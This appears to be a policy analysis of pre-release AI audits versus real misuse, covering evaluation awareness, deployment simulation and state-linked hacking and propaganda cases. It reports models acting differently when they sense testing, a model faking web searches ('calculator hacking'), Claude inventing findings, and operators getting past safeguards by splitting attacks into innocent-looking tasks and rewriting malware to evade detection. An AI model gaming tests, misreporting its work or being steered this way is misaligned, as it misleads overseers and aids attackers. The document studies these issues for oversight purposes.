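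The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model, GPT-5.4, read 3,000 answers from each and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a prompt also correlated only weakly with whether the answer mentioned a test, at below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, the correlation was no better than for a random direction. An auditor who finds no mention of tests in the answers, or even in the chain of thought, therefore can't conclude that the model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

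An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and at some layers the probe did worse than chance. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic, length and style, although the matched pairs make it less likely that the probe relied on those differences. Heidari and colleagues did not examine whether the models behaved better when they recognised a test.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models saying they are being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the kind of test a model mentions. In its closest comparison, models refused 3.9 percentage points more often when their reasoning had already mentioned a safety test. Mentioning an ability test made a difference of only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The comparison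 is imperfect because the groups of answers also differed in other ways.

If these results are typical, refusal rates measured in tests are somewhat too high. The effect seems small compared with the 25-point change that a false reason produced in the terrorism pilot, but it may be larger in the newest models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model's outputs referred so often to being tested.

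### Replaying real conversations

One way to avoid artificial tests is to use conversations that people have actually had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method for this, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
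2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The developer fixes the list of misbehaviours and the grading instructions, then counts how often each one occurs. The counts are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, producing hateful content and helping with crimes. For comparison, they used OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave.

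The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. There were only 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold; the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the difficult prompts for seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had drawn no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

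The forecasts of exact rates were usually close, with a median error of 1.5-fold, but some were badly wrong. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better guess. Over all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can reduce.

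The method largely solves the problem of evaluation awareness. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

For misuse, the study has more serious gaps. Williams and colleagues left out traffic from the programming interface and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, along with business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Hackers tend to need these services, and the espionage campaign of 2025 ran through a coding agent. The study also left out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, a setting that a careful spy would presumably choose. A separate experiment did simulate 120,000 coding sessions, but only those of OpenAI employees.

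The study also measured how models misbehave, not how users run campaigns. Some of the 20 categories come close to measuring misuse, since they cover how often a model complies with requests for help with crimes. But the grader judged one reply at a time. If an operator asked for 1,000 harmless-looking posts for 1,000 fake accounts, the grader would rate each reply acceptable. And because the conversations come from users of an older model, they can't include people drawn to the new model by its new capabilities.

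OpenAI says that replaying past conversations with a new model could measure its other properties. For example, a developer could replay conversations from accounts it has banned and see how much more the new model would have helped them. Outside auditors would find this difficult because the records are private. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data.

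### Rare events

Suppose an auditor examines *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no misuse. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%, which is where the rule of thumb for failed red-team attempts comes from:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n*

After 100,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

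| Conversations examined without finding a case | Highest plausible rate | Possible cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.3 million | 2.3 in a million | 2,300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

These figures assume that the grader recognises every case. If it misses half of them, the possible numbers double.

In practice the limits are stricter, because one odd reply doesn't establish a pattern. To find new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 conversations and required at least ten examples of each kind. Even if their audit noticed everything that appeared ten times, they could rule out only behaviours more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A campaign that sent 5,000 messages among a billion would be exactly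 at that limit and would contribute about five messages to a random sample of a million, probably with nothing to connect them.

For rare and severe misuse, it is therefore better to make the dangerous request directly than to wait for it to turn up. OpenAI presents its simulation as an addition to red-teaming for this reason. Williams and colleagues also suggest deliberately sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards. Red-teaming can show how a model responds to a dangerous request, but not how many people will make one. If a model helps with weapons or attacks on power grids, its developer hardly needs to know how many people will ask to see that it should fix the problem.

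### Models that users can alter

Publishing the weights undermines the premise that test results hold in real use, because people may then use a modified version of the model that the auditor tested. In the *CTC Sentinel* pilot, two models that third parties had stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the terrorism-related requests.

Modifying a model after release undermines some audit findings more than others. Findings about refusals and filters no longer hold once somebody alters the model. A finding that the model *can* do something dangerous remains true of the original file, although Hadley notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse. A finding that it *cannot* do something is less secure, since users may add the missing ability with fine-tuning or better tools. An auditor of an open-weight model should therefore focus on what the model can do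 after determined attempts to modify it, and give little weight to its refusals.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the view that reviewing the safeguards of open models is pointless, since users can also weaken closed models by fine-tuning them. If an open model fails a review, he thinks governments could ban it by acting against the websites and cloud companies that host it. He concedes that American law can't easily reach hosts abroad. A ban might therefore keep a dangerous model from casual criminals, but probably not from a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one copy.

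### Somebody acts on the finding

Zhang cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the general public as an example of a company following its own safety policy. Nearly all published policies of this kind set thresholds for weapons and hacking. Zhang also repeats Bengio and colleagues' doubt that such promises would hold under commercial pressure.

Findings have not always changed a release. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks but published the weights anyway. Other open models already performed about as well, so the extra risk was probably small.

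The Chinese company Moonshot is a second example. It put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to *CTC Sentinel*, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The result may have seemed mild enough to justify that, but nothing in the process required Moonshot to consider it.

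Governments can force developers to act, sometimes after a model's release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company responded by switching both off for everyone, only days after their release. It could not have done this with an open-weight model.

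An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, with a classified test of their hacking ability. MacCarthy writes that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Barnett and Thiergart propose a stronger rule, under which developers would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and stop development if outside experts found the justification inadequate. At present a developer can usually treat an inconclusive audit as permission to go ahead, but under this rule it would be a reason to wait.

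### Which kinds of misuse the argument fits

| Kind of misuse | Present before release | Detectable | Holds in real use | Somebody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes, the ability is in the weights | Yes, on simulated networks | Ability yes; safeguards doubtful, since defenders make similar requests | Likely, because most developers' policies set a threshold |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Partly; the knowledge is, the laboratory is not | Yes for help to novices, much less for help to states | For closed models, while filters hold and nobody steals the weights | Likely, for the same reason |
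| Propaganda and surveillance | Barely; most models can write and summarise | The ability is easy to find but tells the auditor little | Poorly, since harm depends on who is asking and on scale | Less likely, since American testing agreements cover hacking, biological and chemical risks |

The argument is strongest for hacking with a closed model, where an auditor can measure a specific ability and the developer can still restrict it. It is weaker for weapons when the user is a state, mainly because testers can't easily match a state's skill and patience. For propaganda and surveillance, even the premise that the danger exists before release is doubtful. An audit can still help there if it focuses on how the developer will recognise and ban such users, since the model's output will seldom identify them.

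## State-linked hacking compared with the tests done before release

Recorded hacking campaigns provide a way to check the argument for audits. For each campaign, the relevant facts are what the developer tested before release, what it concluded, what happened afterwards and what a structural audit could have added. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested the models, sold access to them and investigated the misuse, so outsiders must take much of it on trust.

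### The tests of Claude 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it published the results of its hacking tests in their system card. Most were capture-the-flag challenges involving websites, cryptography, server software, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and small networks. Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges, 5 of the 15 medium ones and 3 of the 14 hard ones. Anthropic roughly estimated that an expert would need less than an hour and a half for an easy challenge and much more than four hours for a hard one. On Cybench, a public collection of such challenges, each model solved 22 of 39.

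A model passed a challenge if any one of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), so the scores show what the models could do at their best and are a poor measure of reliability.

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, carried out the evaluation with Anthropic. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52%). The category results in the system card add up to the same numbers of successes but 58 challenges, which would make the rates 53% and 43%. The difference doesn't change the general picture, but an auditor would want to know which total is correct.

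The most realistic tests used three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each, on which Opus 4 worked with a scaffold that researchers had designed for network attacks. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, but published no scores. It didn't test Sonnet 4 this way. The American and British AI institutes also tested Opus 4 for hacking ability before release, but the system card doesn't include their findings.

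Anthropic separately tested whether the models would comply with malicious coding requests. The test used 150 clearly prohibited tasks and 100 borderline or harmless ones. Without additional safeguards, Opus 4 responded appropriately in 88% of cases and Sonnet 4 in 90%. Anthropic says its safeguards raised both scores to nearly 100%.

Anthropic concluded that neither model had "catastrophically risky" hacking abilities. Its safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so no score would have automatically led to stronger protections. The company did informally describe scenarios that would worry it, including a model that let elite hackers run many more operations at once, possibly with an expert-built scaffold.

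Irregular gave a more detailed account of the tests that summer. In one multi-step attack on a website, Opus 4 succeeded in well over half of its attempts, while Sonnet 3.7 had succeeded in fewer than 1%. But both Claude 4 models had trouble keeping a long plan on track. In one test, Sonnet 4 failed to save a script because a folder was missing. It created the folder, then abandoned the script and tried something else. Irregular wrote that such planning remained difficult "without extensive scaffolding". Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short summary from July, mentions the weakness but leaves out the qualification about scaffolding.

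### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

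Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the individual steps of the attack, from mapping a network to sorting stolen data. People picked the targets and approved the most consequential steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an actual break-in. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operators misrepresented their purpose to the model. Anthropic bases its estimate on the volume and speed of requests, which at times reached several per second, but doesn't explain how it weighed one task against another. The figure is therefore better read as "most of the routine work" than as a measurement.

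The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. It divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to several copies of Claude. It also tracked the attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source security testing programs, and the group's main technical contribution was to connect them.

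This framework may have supplied what the model lacked in the tests. A model that loses its plan after an unexpected error can still do useful work if other software stores the plan and assigns the next task. The evidence for this is indirect, though. Anthropic also credits Claude with keeping context over several days and writing the files that recorded the campaign's progress, so it isn't clear how much the framework contributed. Some of the model's weaknesses also remained. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

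Another weakness of the comparison with the Claude 4 tests is that Anthropic's report names Claude Code but no model version. The two Claude 4 models are the natural candidates because they came out four months before Anthropic detected the campaign. But Opus 4.1 followed in August, and the operators may have used more than one model.

### Doubts about the report

Several security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic hadn't published any indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that let others check whether they were victims. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get so much cooperation from a model when everyone else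 got obstruction and hallucinations.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports a broader objection, that AI agents couldn't yet complete multi-step tasks unaided and weren't much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. It also reports that China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told an American senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the largest companies.

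Without the missing traces, nobody outside Anthropic could use the report to check the attribution to China or the number of victims, which is a serious problem. The traces matter less for judging the tests. Critics mostly dispute how autonomous and how new the attack was, and they agree that AI speeds up much of the work. Even if Claude had done only half of the tactical work, hackers would still have used a publicly available product against about 30 organisations.

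Some later writing accepts Anthropic's account. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, says the campaign "marked a qualitative change", but it cites Anthropic's own report for this, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

### How an audit of Claude 4 might have helped

A thorough test of the models with a scaffold that kept track of the plan would have been the obvious addition. Anthropic had the means to do this, since it ran Opus 4 on three simulated networks with such a scaffold. An auditor could have asked for the scores with and without it and reported the difference. If the scaffold had solved most of the planning problem, the July finding would have been much less reassuring.

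An audit would also have covered Claude Code, which was part of the release. The auditor could have asked how well Anthropic could connect harmless-looking requests and how long it would take to notice a campaign. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and started building early-warning systems for autonomous attacks, which suggests there was room for improvement in May.

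Anthropic acknowledged that its first alignment assessment of Opus 4 left out most of the interpretability tools it expected to use one day. But examining the models' internals would probably have added little, because even a sound refusal mechanism may not react to a request that looks like routine technical work.

None of this makes it likely that an audit would have stopped the release. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, so a worrying score would have had no fixed consequence. Its conclusion was also defensible under its policy, which was written to prevent economic catastrophe rather than a handful of espionage intrusions. But a state can do a lot of damage with a model that falls well short of catastrophic ability, and a test designed to rule out catastrophe will miss that risk. An audit could most plausibly have helped Anthropic detect the campaign sooner.

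### A year of banned accounts

One campaign is weak evidence about hackers in general. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

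| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm and the observed or potential impact. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, an account can score high even if no victim is known. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would work.

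The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring method could also explain some of it. A more capable model contributes more to whatever a hacker asks for, so scores could go up even if hackers hadn't changed. The score also gives extra weight to work inside a victim's network, so the finding that the riskiest accounts do such work is partly a result of how the score is calculated.

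The accounts are not a representative sample of hackers who use AI, or even of those Anthropic banned, because *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) includes only cases with enough detail for a full assessment. A careful operator who spread the work over many accounts would leave less detail in each and could easily be left out. The share of accounts that used Claude Code, 80%, may also be higher than the true share, because a coding agent probably leaves a fuller record than a short chat.

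GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It differed in the framework that linked these techniques. An auditor who counted the techniques a model could perform would have seen nothing unusual, which is another reason to test models with a scaffold.

Guru and colleagues don't say which model versions the accounts used, so their findings can't be matched to particular system cards, but the kinds of task can still be compared. Most of the banned accounts used Claude both to write malware and to hide it from security software. None of the categories in Claude 4's ability tests measured either skill. Anthropic's separate set of malicious coding requests did cover malware, but the published score combined those results with results from borderline and harmless tasks.

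An auditor with access to ban records could base test tasks on what hackers did with the previous model. The tests would cover common kinds of misuse that competition-style challenges leave out, but not new kinds that a stronger model makes possible.

### The hacking cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five hacking operations at length, only one of which has a fairly clear link to a state.

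That operation is GTG-20006, which Anthropic describes as Russian espionage. The company says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

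GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if they did, to rewrite it until they no longer did. Attackers normally lose time when a security product starts detecting their malware, and this process made that delay much shorter.

The second group, GTG-10007, has a weaker link to the state. Its operators spoke Chinese and were probably based in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations and ran agents that looked for software flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that its automated collection of documents matched the priorities of state intelligence. But Anthropic names no agency,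 and it reports that the operators focused their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. The students may have been working for themselves, for a contractor or for the state.

The other three operations were a set of break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion; attacks by a Russian-speaking criminal who moved from hotel booking systems to AI companies; and attacks on European political parties by a lone French-speaking activist. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises Anthropic's main conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over individuals. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable, so they show what some small groups can do, not what is typical. But if a student can run an operation that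 used to need a government's resources, testers are using an outdated threat profile when they assume unskilled attackers will mount only simple attacks.

Anthropic has answered one of the criticisms of its 2025 report by publishing indicators of compromise for several of these cases, including GTG-20006.

Anthropic names only the model families, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, for the hacking cases as a group, so outsiders can't match each campaign to the tests of the model involved. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, of which Opus 4.6 completed half on average, had no active defenders. GTG-20006 relied on being able to keep attacking after somebody had noticed, which this test could not measure. An audit that included security products and repeated attempts to get past them would have been much closer to the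 real operation.

Tests of the model also don't cover the use of stolen API keys, which featured in the criminal cases. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to a programming interface. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. The stolen keys gave the attackers free computing and made their activity look like a legitimate customer's. A state could do the same. Checking customers' identities is therefore not enough, and an auditor should also find out whether the developer would notice if a customer's account were suddenly used for hacking.

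Outside testers can become targets too. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, mainly to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. One of the break-ins went through a vendor's automated evaluation sandbox. All the attempts to reach the unreleased model failed, but they show that anyone with early access, including an auditor, needs at least as much protection as the developer would want.

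### Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a pre-release finding changing the release. In Anthropic's internal testing, the model was far better than earlier ones at building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into working components of an attack and combine these into a complete chain, and that this was a primary reason for not offering the model to the public. The British test on the simulated network gave a similar result.

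On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only through *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for organisations that protect important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, present the programme as a direct response to the model's skill at security tasks. The programmer Simon Willison, who found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable, quotes Anthropic's conditions for a wider release. The company first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to test them on an Opus model that posed less risk.

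Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. As in later versions, a weaker model answered the requests that the safeguards blocked. At the time this was Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* adds that Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, went only to selected defenders and infrastructure providers. By October, Anthropic had turned this restricted access into a permanent three-tier scheme to which security professionals can apply.

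This affected who could use the model, when and with what protections. People with privileged access made the finding by testing the model's abilities, and there is no sign that examining the weights or activations played a part. Anthropic tested its own model and voluntarily held it back, so the case shows that an audit can change a release when the developer wants it to.

The hacking campaigns that Anthropic reported in September involved its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. In April the company had reasonably judged Opus models less risky than Mythos Preview, its strongest model. But restricting Mythos Preview did nothing to prevent campaigns for which weaker models were good enough.

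### Why no hacking with Fable or Mythos has come to light

In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse of these models in the report is a case of illicit distillation, in which Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic says its safeguards spoiled the attempt and that Zhipu moved on to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

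One explanation for the absence of hacking cases is that the restrictions worked. The best evidence for this is that Zhipu, a motivated user, ran into the safeguards, gave up and switched to another target. That switch also shows the limits of a single company's precautions. Anthropic reports from its own research that copying a strong model can pass on dangerous abilities even if the copied answers contain little about hacking or biology.

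Another explanation is that too little time had passed. Fable 5 was available for at most 12 of the 39 weeks that the report covers, and for less than that in practice, because an American export-control order led Anthropic to switch it off within days of release. Suppose that the five hacking operations began at random times during the 39 weeks, and that every one that began after 9 June used Fable. The chance that none of them used it would be the chance that all five began earlier:

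*(27 / 39)⁵ ≈ 0.16*

If half of the later operations had used Fable, the chance would rise to about 43%. These assumptions are crude, and the report covers only selected cases, but they show that an absence of cases over such a short period is weak evidence. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 four months after releasing Claude 4 and published its report two months after that.

Misuse may also have happened without Anthropic detecting it. Developers' threat reports include only the misuse that the developers detected, so they can't show how much went undetected. If a hacker's request to Fable goes to Opus 4.8 and Opus helps, Anthropic might record the case as misuse of Opus. Anthropic doesn't say how it counts such cases.

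The published evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations, and they may all be partly true. An auditor could narrow them down by asking Anthropic how many hacking requests its safeguards blocked and how much each model is used, then comparing each model's cases with its usage. The auditor could also run harmless imitation hacking campaigns from unannounced accounts and count how many the company notices. A high detection rate would make the clean record much more convincing.

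| Case | Tested before release | Concluded | What happened later | What a structural audit could have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Chinese state-sponsored, according to Anthropic; model version unknown) | If a Claude 4 model: 31 of 48 challenges for Opus 4, 25 of 48 for Sonnet 4, and three simulated networks with a scaffold for Opus 4, without published scores | No catastrophic hacking ability; weak long-range planning | About 30 targets and a handful of intrusions, with a framework that kept track of the attack | Scores with and without a scaffold; a check on whether monitoring connects small tasks |
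| 832 banned accounts (mixed, mostly not attributed in public) | Varies, since the study names no versions; for Claude 4, mainly competition-style challenges | Varies | Two-thirds used Claude to write malware, and 6.5% to move through a network | Test tasks drawn from the misuse of earlier models |
| GTG-20006 (linked to Russia) | Unknown, since Anthropic names only model families; the British network test of Opus 4.6 had no defenders | Suitable for general release | More than 20 organisations targeted; malware rewritten whenever security products recognised it | Tests against active defences; a check on how fast the developer spots a campaign |
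| GTG-10007 (Chinese-speaking; state link unproven) | Unknown, for the same reason | Suitable for general release | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | Long tests of automated searches for flaws; threat profiles that allow for skilled work by novices |
| Mythos Preview | Exploit building and simulated attacks | Too risky for general release without new safeguards | Restricted access in April 2026; public release of the same class with safeguards in June; no hacking cases found by August | Numbers of blocked requests; a measured detection rate |

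## State-linked surveillance and propaganda compared with the tests done before release

Hacking tests measure a skill that many models lack, but surveillance and propaganda mostly need writing, translation, summarising and routine programming, which every useful model can do. An auditor looking for a dangerous ability will therefore usually find nothing unusual. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in what an account does over time, which auditors can't do before release because the model has no accounts to study.

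### Plans for monitoring social media

Some users OpenAI banned in 2025 appeared to work for Chinese government bodies or their suppliers. One, who described the client as a government, asked ChatGPT for project plans and publicity for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

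ChatGPT contributed documents in both cases. Neither user asked it to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not determine whether any agency had used the tools. Two other users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which didn't include the answers. OpenAI mentions no refusals in any of these cases.

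A competent official could have written the proposals without help, so the model probably added little. It may have added more in a February 2025 case in which people who claimed to send reports on Western protests to the Chinese security services used ChatGPT to debug their monitoring tool. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes this case.

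### A refusal that did not stop a campaign

In mid-October 2025, the user whom OpenAI later linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model.

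Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) led with the refusal, and a test that counted refusals would also have recorded a success. The campaign went ahead anyway. It was weak, but there is little sign that the refusal was the reason. The videos OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views each, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Across all its campaigns, the user's unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

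Audience figures are a poor measure of harassment, because it may be aimed at one person. The same user described spreading a fake obituary of a living dissident, filing thousands of false complaints to get another's account restricted, and sending operators disguised as American immigration officials to warn a third. OpenAI found public traces that matched some of these claims, including the obituary. It could not prove the others, but it warned against dismissing reports that dissidents had gone quiet as a result. ChatGPT's only known role in the harassment was editing the user's reports about it.

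The other state-related case from February 2026 concerned Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. Its users had ChatGPT write and translate posts, and OpenAI mentions no refusals. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000 followers. This is a single batch, but it suggests that a post's reach depended much more on the account than on the model that wrote it.

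OpenAI rated Rybar's activity at the top of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade how far an influence operation spreads. The scale runs from Category 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category 6. Category 4 includes content that mainstream media pick up.

### Fake researchers and fake journalists

In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to an operation it calls "Dark Clark". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers it and an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark's Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), local employees who didn't know whom they worked for appear to have produced most of the centre's original content.

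The operation's widest effect came from a hoax in Peru. In their internal reports, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

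The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. The fake documents and audio scripts they generated were a small part of the work. The highest-rated operation OpenAI has found therefore relied mainly on traditional impersonation, and a better test of ChatGPT's writing would not have predicted it.

The model mattered more to the Iranian operators. According to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*, they gave it English drafts, then had it adapt them to each publication's requirements and write the emails to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared under seven invented names. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that AI was "valuable to them above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it made the prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. OpenAI rated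 the articles Category 4. CNA reported that the operators' social media comments, also written with ChatGPT, rarely got more than a few dozen likes, views or replies. OpenAI thought the operators might be a company working for hire but couldn't identify it, so the link to the Iranian state is unproven. None of these news reports mentions ChatGPT refusing a request.

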